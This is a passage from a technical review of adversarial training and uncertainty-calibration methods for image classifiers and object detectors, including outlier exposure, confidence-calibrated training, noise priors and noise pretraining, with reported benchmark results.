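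In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the limit and takes many small steps that raise the loss. After each step, it resets any pixel that has exceeded the limit to the limit. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Stutz and colleagues used 40 steps, so training entirely on such images takes about 41 times the computation of ordinary training. A one-step attack only doubles the computation but is weaker.

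### Attacks on object detectors

A detector's training loss is the sum of a classification loss and a box loss, and a change to the image that raises one can lower the other. Suppose slightly brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 0.8 and lowers the box loss by 0.5. An attack that tries to raise the sum would brighten the pixel, which makes the box easier to predict.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found that the two gradients differ in size and direction. Its method therefore creates two altered images, one from each loss, and trains on whichever gives the higher total loss. It takes one gradient step per image and can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the mAP of a detector on VOC2007 after different kinds of training. DAG and RAP are attacks from earlier work that were not used in training.

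| Training | Clean images | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attack on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Attack on class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Attack on box loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Stronger of the two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

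Choosing the stronger attack worked better in every column than attacking the sum. But it lowered the detector's score on clean images by 24.1 points, a third of the original score. On COCO, the same method raised the score under the RAP attack from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered the clean score from 39.8 to 27.8. This is a serious drawback for vehicles, since most will encounter far more ordinary scenes than deliberate attacks.

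RobustDet, a later design, detects whether an image is clean or adversarial and adjusts its weights accordingly. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it beats Zhang and Wang's method on both kinds of image, but its score is still at least 20 points lower under attack. *LipSSD* (2026) describes adversarial training as the most common of the detector defences that lack formal guarantees. It also warns that this training usually depends on a specific attack, size limit and loss, so the protection may not carry over to other attacks or detectors.

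### The cost in clean accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the adversary can make examples of different classes look the same. Stutz and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two inputs, 0 and ε, where 40% of the examples are cats at 0 and 60% are dogs at ε. An ordinary classifier separates them perfectly. But the adversary can move every cat to ε and every dog to 0, so the classifier has to learn both labels for both inputs. Its best response is to assign "dog" a probability of 0.6 at both inputs, so it gets every cat wrong even without an attack.

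On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues measured an error rate on clean images of 8.3% after ordinary training and 19.4% after training only on adversarial images. An even mix of clean and adversarial images gave 16.6%. On a dataset of house numbers, the same mix did not reduce accuracy, with an error rate of 3.4% compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that raising a parameter that controls the trade-off made networks more accurate under attack and less accurate on clean images.

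The best reply to this objection is *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which improved accuracy and robustness together. Developers usually build a detector by fine-tuning a classifier already trained on ImageNet, that is, training it further on images with boxes drawn around the objects. Chen and colleagues first tried starting from classifiers trained on adversarial images or with other strong augmentation. These classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones, but after fine-tuning, the resulting detectors did only about as well as ordinary detectors, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted COCO images.

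They therefore added the adversarial images during fine-tuning. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses Zhang and Wang's rule for choosing the stronger attack, but also trains on the clean image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using their mean and variance. Adversarial images produce values with a different mean and variance, so Det-AdvProp gives these images their own normalisation layers. It discards those layers after training, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

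Chen and colleagues tested six sizes of the EfficientDet detector. Det-AdvProp raised scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean COCO images and by 0.8 to 2.7 on corrupted ones. On VOC2012, which the detectors had not trained on, the gain was 0.2 to 0.8 points. The larger gains in the abstract, of up to 1.1, 3.8 and 1.3 points, come from combining Det-AdvProp with another augmentation method. Among the corrupted images, Det-AdvProp helped most on those with random noise, which were the most similar to its training images.

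These gains are useful but small compared with the damage from corruption. The second-largest detector scored 49.8 on clean images and 32.8 on corrupted ones even with Det-AdvProp. The strength of the attack also had to match the size of the detector, because the stronger version slightly lowered the clean scores of the three smallest detectors. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results are evidence of robustness only.

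### Hidden parts and printed patches

Changes of a few brightness levels per pixel are rare outside a laboratory, but objects often hide one another. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, argued that some kinds of occlusion are too rare for any dataset to include them all. They trained a second network, the adversary, to hide the parts of an object that the detector relied on most, by altering the detector's internal features rather than pixels. One of their detectors represents each object as a 6-by-6 grid of features. The adversary ranks the grid positions by how much hiding them would harm detection, and the algorithm sets 12 of the top 18 to zero. Another adversary distorts the object's shape by rotating groups of features by up to 10 degrees. Neither adversary changes the object's label.

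On VOC2007, this detector scored 57.0 without an adversary and 57.3 when the algorithm hid random positions. It scored 58.5 when the occlusion adversary kept learning alongside the detector, and 57.5 when the adversary learned only beforehand. Adding a rotation adversary raised the score to 58.9. With the stronger VGG16 network, the two adversaries together raised the score from 69.1 to 71.4. In these tests, a worst-case adversary helped more than random noise, provided it adapted to the detector.

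The new mistakes are more worrying for anyone who wants a cautious detector. In one example, the adversary had learned to hide the wheels of bicycles, and the detector began to mistake a wheelchair for a bicycle. Hiding part of an object while keeping its label trains the detector to name the object from less evidence, whereas a cautious detector would become less certain.

An attacker can also print a pattern designed to fool detectors and stick it on an object. *IPG* (2025) generates such patches for training, and reports that detectors become more robust both to those patches and to ordinary occlusion. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) train without an adversary. They use 780 training images from a fixed camera above a street, and the attacker hides a car by putting a patch on its roof. They tried adversarial fine-tuning but found it highly unstable with so few images. ARMOR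 instead places patches of random pixels on the cars. It also blacks out everything outside the boxes around the cars in one phase of training, then brings back full images so that the detector doesn't mistake any visible background for a car.

The main measure was how confident the detector was, on average, that a real car was present. With ordinary fine-tuning, a patch designed against the detector lowered this confidence to 0.14. Training with random patches raised it to 0.25, adding the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59, and the complete method reached 0.62. Most of the improvement therefore came from the black backgrounds. A stronger attack lowered the complete method's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

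Every object measured in this test is a car, so high confidence is desirable and the results don't measure calibration. *ARMOR* also includes a test with motion blur, in which its training made the detector worse at finding cars without patches. Average confidence on those cars was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. On blurred cars with printed patches, ARMOR did better, at 0.59 compared with 0.23.

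### How adversarial training affects confidence

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that, across a large set of classifiers, those with adversarial training tended to be less overconfident, and their confidence helped to identify wrong answers on both clean and adversarial images. This may be surprising, because standard adversarial training trains a classifier to be highly confident in the original label for every permitted change. The example with cats at 0 and dogs at ε suggests a reason. Adversarial training there gives the classifier contradictory labels, much as annotators who disagree would, and this lowers its confidence to 0.6. Its accuracy also falls to 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated but much less accurate than before.

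*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) grouped test images by how easily a small change altered an ordinary classifier's answer. Predictions were generally overconfident for the images easiest to attack and well calibrated for the hardest. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where predictions were fairly well calibrated even for the images easiest to attack.

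Extreme confidence can also make a classifier look robust when it isn't. In the three-pixel example, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If all the scores were multiplied by 1,000, p would be so close to 1 that a computer would round this factor to zero. A gradient attack would then have no direction to follow, but the classifier would still make the same mistakes. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some forms of adversarial training have this kind of effect, and that rescaling the overconfident models' scores with a temperature removed much of their apparent robustness.

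### Labels that fade with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method that Stutz and colleagues proposed, changes the label as well as the image. The further the adversary moves an image, the closer its target gets to equal probability for every class. For K classes, the target is

λ × (the original label) + (1 − λ) × 1/K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

where ρ controls how quickly the label fades. They used ρ = 10, which is very fast. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for an unchanged image, 0.41 when the change is a tenth of the limit, and 0.10 when it is half the limit. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, so the network still learns to recognise them.

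This resolves the conflict between the cats and dogs. Among the examples at 0, 40% are cats and 60% are dogs that the adversary moved there. The target for those dogs is now half "cat" and half "dog", so the best probability of "cat" is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. By the same reasoning, the probability of "dog" at ε is 0.8. The classifier gets every clean example right, although it is now underconfident.

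Stutz and colleagues paired the method with abstention: the system rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system rejected at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly. The table gives results in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. All rows except the first and last show error rates among accepted images.

| Test | Ordinary training | Half clean, half adversarial | Fading labels |
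|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, none rejected | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Attack within the training limit | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same attack, twice the limit | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Attack limited by L2 norm | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Non-adversarial corruptions | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Noise images the network accepts | 83.3 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The middle column strongly supports the objection that adversarial training protects only against the changes used in training. Doubling the limit, or measuring the change by a different norm, made the protection almost useless. Fading labels helped a great deal against the L2 attack but hardly at all against the original attack at twice the limit. On the house numbers, however, they cut the error at twice the limit from 88.4% to 53.1%.

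Standard adversarial training made the network less sensitive to corruption. Its error rose by only 0.7 points from 15.5% on accepted clean images, compared with a rise of 4.9 points for ordinary training. It still made more mistakes on corrupted images than ordinary training did, because its error on clean images was already much higher. The lower error with fading labels could come partly from rejecting difficult images instead of recognising them, which would be a success for a cautious system. To handle natural changes, Robey trained on variation that a model had learned from data instead of on small changes to each pixel.

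The last row is the most relevant to unfamiliar inputs. Its images are random noise that an adversary altered to make the network as confident as possible. The fading-label network rejected all of them, although it was trained only on altered photographs. This is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, because the pixel values stay within the normal range. However, noise is far easier to recognise as strange than a foggy street.

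### Training on the uncertainty score

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, tested detection of unfamiliar photographs as well as noise. They used ensembles of five networks with dropout left on, ran each network ten times per image and measured how much the 50 predictions disagreed. Their score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, so it reflects missing knowledge rather than ambiguous data. With two classes, if one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives "dog" 90%, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both networks give each class 50%, the score is zero because their predictions agree, even though each is uncertain.

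The adversary changes each training image to minimise this disagreement. Training then penalises the ensemble unless the disagreement rises in proportion to the size of the change. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar images. The table shows how well the score separated familiar from unfamiliar images when fewer than 1% of familiar images could be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

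| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Attack on labels | Attack on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope, another image collection | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
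| 200 ImageNet classes | Random noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Standard adversarial training, which attacks the labels, helped little except in recognising noise. Attacking the uncertainty score worked very well for the simplest images, but it made CIFAR-10 networks worse at detecting house numbers and barely improved the only test in which both the familiar and unfamiliar images were full-size photographs. Two of these results fall below the minimum score of 0.75 claimed in the abstract. Accuracy on familiar images fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes, and by no more than 2% elsewhere. The ImageNet ensemble took 39 hours of processor time to train, compared with 14 for an ordinary one.

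Everett and colleagues also attacked the unfamiliar images to make them harder to detect. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained on the uncertainty score, the attack instead made house numbers easier to detect, raising the result from 0.68 to 0.84. This casts some doubt on what the ensembles learned. A plausible explanation is that the ensemble had partly learned to recognise the adversary's characteristic pattern of pixel changes, which a photograph of an unfamiliar scene would not contain.

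## Noise as an example of what the predictor does not know

Fading labels and attacks on the uncertainty score both start from photographs of familiar objects. Developers can instead train the predictor to answer "unsure" on inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as photographs of other things, pure static, or training examples obscured by heavy noise. The choice of these inputs largely determines which unfamiliar inputs the predictor will later label "unsure".

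### A penalty for confidence on outliers

The standard version is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The method adds a second term to the ordinary loss, for outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs:

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[H(U; f(x′))], with H(U; f) = −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ

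Here f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of a familiar image x, and x′ is an outlier. U is the uniform distribution over the K classes, H is the cross-entropy between U and the classifier's output, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees a photograph of a ladder, which is not one of the ten. It gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. With natural logarithms, the penalty is −(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01)/10, or 4.15. The lowest possible penalty is log 10, or 2.30, which the classifier would get by giving every class 0.1. The derivative of the penalty with respect to a class score is the probability of that class minus 0.1. A training step therefore lowers the highest score in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09.

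Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images so that accuracy would hardly change. The avoidable part of the ladder's penalty, 1.85, then counts as 0.93, which is about the loss on a familiar image when the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.4.

They trained each classifier normally and then fine-tuned it with both terms, for ten passes over the data in most of the image experiments. For classifiers of small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web. The researchers first removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR collections. They then tested the classifiers on outliers from other sources, such as textures, scenes and synthetic noise. The table shows the percentage of familiar images the system would wrongly flag if its confidence threshold were strict enough to catch 95% of the outliers.

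| Familiar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5 | 28.2 |

These large improvements extend to text. The false alarm rate of a question classifier that used Wikipedia sentences as its outliers fell from 43.5% to 0.8% when it had to catch 90% of the unfamiliar texts. Still, a system that caught 95% of outliers would raise an alarm on more than a third of ordinary CIFAR-100 images, and a vehicle with that false alarm rate would often hesitate unnecessarily.

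False-alarm rates, like mAP, depend only on how the images rank by confidence, so Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration on a mixture of familiar images and outliers. Any confident answer about an outlier counts as an error in this test, because the outlier has no correct class. Outlier exposure with temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling alone.

The house-number classifier also became less confident on inputs quite unlike the outliers in its training. Those outliers were ordinary photographs, yet its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% when the task was to detect icons such as emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% for letters of the alphabet. This is the best evidence so far that training on one kind of unfamiliar input can make a predictor less confident on other kinds.

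### Why noisy photographs make poor outliers

Noise would be a much more convenient source of outliers because it needs no extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to the training images and using the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images worked poorly whenever those images were at all complex.

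The reverse transfer worked. With photographs from the web as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarms on a Gaussian noise test fell from 14.4% to 0.7%. Training a classifier on real photographs can therefore lower its confidence on static, even though training on static does not do the same for unfamiliar photographs. A likely reason is that static is so easy to recognise. A network can satisfy the penalty by detecting speckle and lowering its confidence only then, without learning what distinguishes a dog from other objects. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar object has no speckle, so the network's confidence stays as it was.

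More elaborate synthetic outliers did somewhat better. An earlier method trains a generative network to produce images near the boundaries between classes, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, although it slightly improved average performance over all thresholds. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers cut the false alarm rate to 11.8%.

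Real outliers also have to be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with outliers from CIFAR-100, its average precision at finding outliers was 78.5% with ten classes of outlier, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes barely helped. The number of images mattered much less. Using only 50,000 of the photographs from the web worked almost as well as using all of them.

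The outliers should also be reasonably close to the familiar data, or the network will again learn an easy shortcut. In the text experiments, cleaning up the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar texts significantly improved detection. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the most difficult outliers, the classifier became slightly worse at recognising plain noise. A developer who wants caution in all new conditions would therefore need both obvious and subtle outliers. For a vehicle, that means collecting many pictures of things that do not belong on a road.

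### Noise images chosen by an adversary

Hein and colleagues tried to make noise more useful for training and deliberately used no outside photographs. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing each pixel at random. They then blurred the results and stretched the contrast back to the full range, so that the noise had smooth patches instead of pure speckle. These images made up half of every training batch.

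The penalty is the logarithm of the highest class probability. Like the penalty in outlier exposure, it is lowest when all classes are equally likely. If the predictor gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.91, the penalty is −0.09, compared with a minimum of −2.30.

Training on random noise images alone did not make the network unsure on all noise. An adversary could start from a noise image on which the network was unsure, change each pixel slightly, and find another noise image on which it was almost certain. Hein and colleagues therefore added this adversary to the training. It could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it used 40 gradient steps to make the network as confident as possible. They then trained the network to be unsure about the resulting image. A change this large would be unsuitable for a photograph of a dog, because it could turn the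 dog into something else, but a noise image changed this much is still noise.

The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise images | Adversarial noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
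| ImageNet classes unlike those in CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Blurred noise altered by an adversary | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The method did not reduce accuracy, and the adversary was clearly necessary to make the network's low confidence on noise robust. The fall in confidence on house numbers is also impressive, because the network never trained on anything like them. On this test, training on noise worked about as well as training on real photographs. The chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image got lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one was 98.1% for Hein and colleagues' network and 98.4% for the one with outlier exposure, although the two networks had different designs.

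But confidence on the three collections of ordinary photographs did not change. A CIFAR-10 network has no class for classrooms, yet it was about 74% confident in its answers about photographs of them, whether or not it had trained on noise. Other networks showed the same pattern. With noise training, a network that had learned house numbers became much less confident about photographs of classrooms (from 0.722 to 0.148), while one that had learned handwritten digits remained confident about handwritten letters (from 0.821 to 0.752). Noise images help when the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones in overall structure, but a familiar road in unfamiliar weather has much the same structure as the road in the training data.

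The letters also show a problem with the uniform target. An "O" looks just like a zero and an "l" like a one, so a sensible person who had to name a digit would not give all ten the same probability. This target is a convention that works well for static but less well for objects that resemble a known class. For example, a predictor should still treat a pedestrian in an unusual costume as probably a pedestrian.

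Hein and colleagues also repeated their test of multiplying noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. Training on adversarial noise raised the median factor needed from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but the factor stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When they forced pixel values back into the valid range, the training reduced the share of images on which the CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident from 99.9% to 3.4%.

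### Doubt at the edge of the data

For predictors of numbers, a uniform answer has no meaning because there are no classes. The natural equivalent is a wide distribution. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add Gaussian noise to each training input and train the network to give a wide bell curve for the noisy copy. Their loss is

−log p(y|x) + γ KL[N(y, σ_y²) ‖ p(·|x̃)], with x̃ = x + ε

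where y is the correct answer for x, ε is the noise, and N(y, σ_y²) is a bell curve around y with a large standard deviation σ_y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution is from this wide curve, and γ sets its weight. If the network predicts a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

log(s/σ_y) + (σ_y² + (y − m)²)/(2s²) − ½

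Suppose a flight arrived 20 minutes late, σ_y is 10 minutes, and the network predicts the right mean for a noisy copy of the flight's data. The divergence is zero if s = 10, 10.4 if s = 2, and only 0.3 if s = 20, so it penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

The target for each noisy copy is centred on the original answer, so the method combines ordinary augmentation with training the predictor to be uncertain. Hafner and colleagues apply the penalty to a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over some of its weights instead of fixed values. The spread of its outputs represents missing knowledge, and a separate output estimates how ambiguous the data are. The penalty widens only the spread that represents missing knowledge.

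They also tried a simpler design, in which the network has an extra output for the probability that an input is out-of-distribution. They trained this output towards 0 on real inputs and 1 on noisy ones. This design makes it easy to see why noisy inputs could raise uncertainty far from the data. If real and noisy inputs are equally numerous, the ideal value of the extra output at a point x is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the real inputs and q that of the noisy ones. Suppose the real inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the noisy inputs spread slightly further. The ideal value is then 0.47 at x = 0, 0.69 at x = 3 and 0.92 at x = 5, so it rises with distance from the centre of the data. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, where noisy inputs carried only their original labels,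 the ideal classifier became more confident with distance.

In this example, fewer than ten noisy inputs in a million lie more than 5 units from the centre, so the real network has very little to learn from at that distance. Hafner and colleagues hypothesize that training for doubt near the boundary of the data is enough to produce doubt everywhere beyond it. This is plausible for a Bayesian network, because uncertain weights, like noisy ones, spread the outputs more widely as inputs move away from the data. For an ordinary classifier, however, the theorem about ReLU networks implies high confidence on inputs very far from the data.

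Their experiments support the hypothesis for simple inputs. In the first, networks learned a wavy curve from points in two narrow bands and were tested between and beyond them. Training began with ten points, and the network selected more one at a time. Both an ordinary and a Bayesian network became overconfident outside the bands when trained without noisy inputs, but with noisy inputs the predicted range widened smoothly where there was no data. The second experiment used records of 700,000 flights, each described by eight numbers, and tested the networks on later flights. Training began with ten labelled flights and added ten at a time. The networks trained with noisy inputs made better predictions for the later flights and gave more accurate uncertainty estimates. The amount of noise hardly affected the result.

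When the networks trained on all 700,000 flights, the advantage disappeared. The Bayesian network scored 4.38 on log loss with or without the noisy inputs, and its typical error was 24.7 minutes with them and 24.6 without. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged that uncertainty estimates matter less when there is plenty of data similar to the test data. They left image classification to future work and suggested it might need more structured noise.

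That caution about images was wise, since noisy photographs failed as outliers. Noise leaves a texture in a photograph that the network can use to recognise it. Adding noise to a list of eight numbers yields another list of eight numbers, which the network can recognise as strange only by its unusual combination of values, and this is what the network should learn to do.

### Moving inputs to where data is sparse

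A noisy copy of an input can easily land among the real data. The network is then trained to make both confident and uncertain predictions for nearly the same input, as the value of 0.47 at the centre of the bell curve shows. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) instead calculate where the data is sparse and put artificial inputs there.

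The procedure first fits a smooth estimate of the data's density, such as a sum of several bell curves. Each pseudo-input starts at a training example and takes repeated steps in the direction that lowers the density fastest. For a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the gradient of the log density at x is −x. If every step is half the size of this gradient, an input that starts at 1 moves to 1.5, 2.25 and then about 3.4, near the edge of the data. The procedure can run before training and needs no second network to generate examples.

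Segonne and colleagues' other change protects the accuracy of the predictions. They say that noise contrastive priors improve uncertainty but make the mean prediction worse, because the same weights determine both. They therefore use separate outputs for the two. The network learns to predict the mean before the penalty on pseudo-inputs trains the outputs that determine the variance. This penalty pulls the predicted uncertainty at the pseudo-inputs towards a level the developer sets beforehand, such as the highest level in the training data.

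In their example with artificial data, a network trained without pseudo-inputs had uncertainty that, far from the data, settled at an arbitrary level. Adding pseudo-inputs close to the data was enough to correct it. They too conclude that developers don't need to cover the whole space of strange inputs. They report robust uncertainty estimates and competitive accuracy on regression and on generative models, which learn to produce new examples.

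The weak point is the density estimate. Segonne and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can put pseudo-inputs in useless places, and density models can be badly wrong about photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained an advanced density model on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers. In pairs with one image from each collection, the model rated the house number as less typical only 16% of the time. Outlier exposure raised this to 76%, but a developer who has suitable outliers could train the classifier on them directly.

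More recent work adds the uncertainty estimate to a finished predictor. In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) train a second model to estimate the predictor's uncertainty, using noisy training examples in a planned sequence, or curriculum. They report that their method, GUIDE, consistently outperforms the best existing approaches on a range of benchmarks.

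### A warm-up on pure noise

All these methods use strange inputs during or after the main training. A method by Jeonghwan Cheon and Se-Bum Paik of KAIST, a South Korean university, uses them only before it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the method in April 2026, following an earlier preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024). Cheon and Paik took inspiration from the spontaneous activity that shapes connections in an animal's brain before birth, when its eyes have not seen anything.

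The developer creates inputs the same size as the real images by drawing each value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each input gets a random label, with every class equally likely, and the developer draws new inputs and labels at every step. The inputs contain no information about the labels, so accuracy stays at chance. The loss still falls because the network learns to stop favouring any class. After this warm-up, the developer trains the network on real data as usual.

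Under cross-entropy loss, random labels have the same average effect as a uniform target. If each of K labels is equally likely, the average loss on a noise image is −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ, which is the penalty used in outlier exposure. The warm-up is therefore outlier exposure with noise as the only outlier, except that the developer removes the penalty before training the network on photographs.

Cheon and Paik argue that this matters because networks are overconfident before any training. Developers normally start with random weights, which produce uneven scores. If an untrained network happens to give one of ten classes a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0, its confidence in that class is 0.45, although its chance of being right is 0.1. The researchers mapped confidence over the whole input space of a tiny network with two inputs and two classes. Before the warm-up, confidence was high in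 some regions and low in others. Afterward, it was close to one half almost everywhere. In larger networks, the warm-up on static also brought confidence on photographs and house numbers close to chance, before the networks had trained on either.

The main experiment used fully connected networks with six layers and 4,000 images from CIFAR-10. After a warm-up and ordinary training, the difference between the networks' average confidence and accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas networks without a warm-up were overconfident. The warmed-up networks also had significantly lower expected calibration error (P < 0.001). With ten networks of each kind, this P value implies that the warmed-up network had the lower error in more than 90 of the 100 possible pairings. The warmed-up networks were more accurate too, but this alone did not explain their better calibration, because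 the difference in calibration remained when Cheon and Paik compared networks at points in training where they were equally accurate.

They repeated the comparison using networks with two to six layers and 500 to 32,000 training images. The warm-up reduced calibration error in every case. It helped most in deep networks trained on little data, which were the most overconfident to begin with. It also worked with feedback alignment, a training rule closer to how a brain might learn.

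Cheon and Paik tested how networks trained on CIFAR-10 handle unfamiliar data by showing them pictures of house numbers. With the warm-up, the networks' confidence on these pictures was significantly lower and closer to 0.1, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. This is encouraging, but Hein and colleagues also found that noise works on house numbers. Training on noise throughout did not lower their networks' confidence on pictures of classrooms or CIFAR-100 photographs. Until somebody tests a warm-up on static with those images, we should expect it to do no better.

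It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the noise. A developer could make an untrained network give every class the same probability by setting the weights of its last layer to zero. Comparing this with the warm-up would show whether training on noise also improves the earlier layers or only makes the network less confident at the start.

The networks in the preprint were small. The six-layer version has 256 units in each hidden layer, about a million weights in total, and none of the convolutional layers that most image classifiers use. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they tested simple tasks and small networks, not standard benchmarks or real applications, but say they are confident that the results will hold for larger models, since those also output probabilities. KAIST's announcement, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), goes further and says the method is expected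 to apply to nearly all deep learning models, including those in self-driving cars and medicine, but it cites no experiment with a larger network. One reason to doubt that the results will scale is that the benefit was greatest when data was scarce, and developers of large models usually have a lot of data. They also train for much longer, which gives the network more time to lose what it learned in the warm-up.

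### Noise after training

*Slumbering to Precision* (Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that is also inspired by the brain but applies noise after training. It imitates the way a sleeping brain replays its memories. The method temporarily converts the last few layers of a trained classifier into a spiking network, whose units either fire or stay silent, and feeds this network random bursts of activity. An input unit fires more often if the feature it represents was stronger, on average, in the training data.

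The method uses no labels. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends fire together and weakens it when the receiving unit fires without the sending one. After many rounds, the researchers convert the layers back to their original form. The noise is designed to resemble the familiar data, and the method never pairs it with the answer "unsure", so any gain in calibration has to come from the reorganised connections.

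There was a considerable gain in some networks. For a ResNet-152 classifier with several added layers, trained on CIFAR-100, replay cut expected calibration error by 79.2% and temperature scaling cut it by 72.8%. Accuracy barely changed. Unlike temperature scaling, which only lowered or preserved this network's confidence, replay raised it for some images and lowered it for others. On ImageNet, the results depended on the design:

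| Network on ImageNet | ECE before | ECE after replay | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy before and after replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 77.7, 77.6 |
| ResNet-152 with added layers | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 76.6, 75.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 69.7, 60.1 |
| GoogLeNet with added layers | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 68.3, 68.2 |

For a network with a single output layer, replay does not help in the first row, and in the third it improves calibration but lowers accuracy by nearly ten points. With extra layers, it roughly matches temperature scaling, which is far simpler. Delanois and colleagues tested much larger networks than Cheon and Paik, so noise can improve calibration at that scale. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these results give no reason to expect the networks to be less confident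 in new conditions.

### The default answer

Even without special training, a network's predictions tend to drift towards a constant default answer when it does not recognise the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by Katie Kang and colleagues, traced this drift to the network's internal features, which unfamiliar inputs tend to activate more weakly than familiar ones do. The output then depends less on the input and more on constants the network learned in training, which approximate the best answer it could give without seeing the input.

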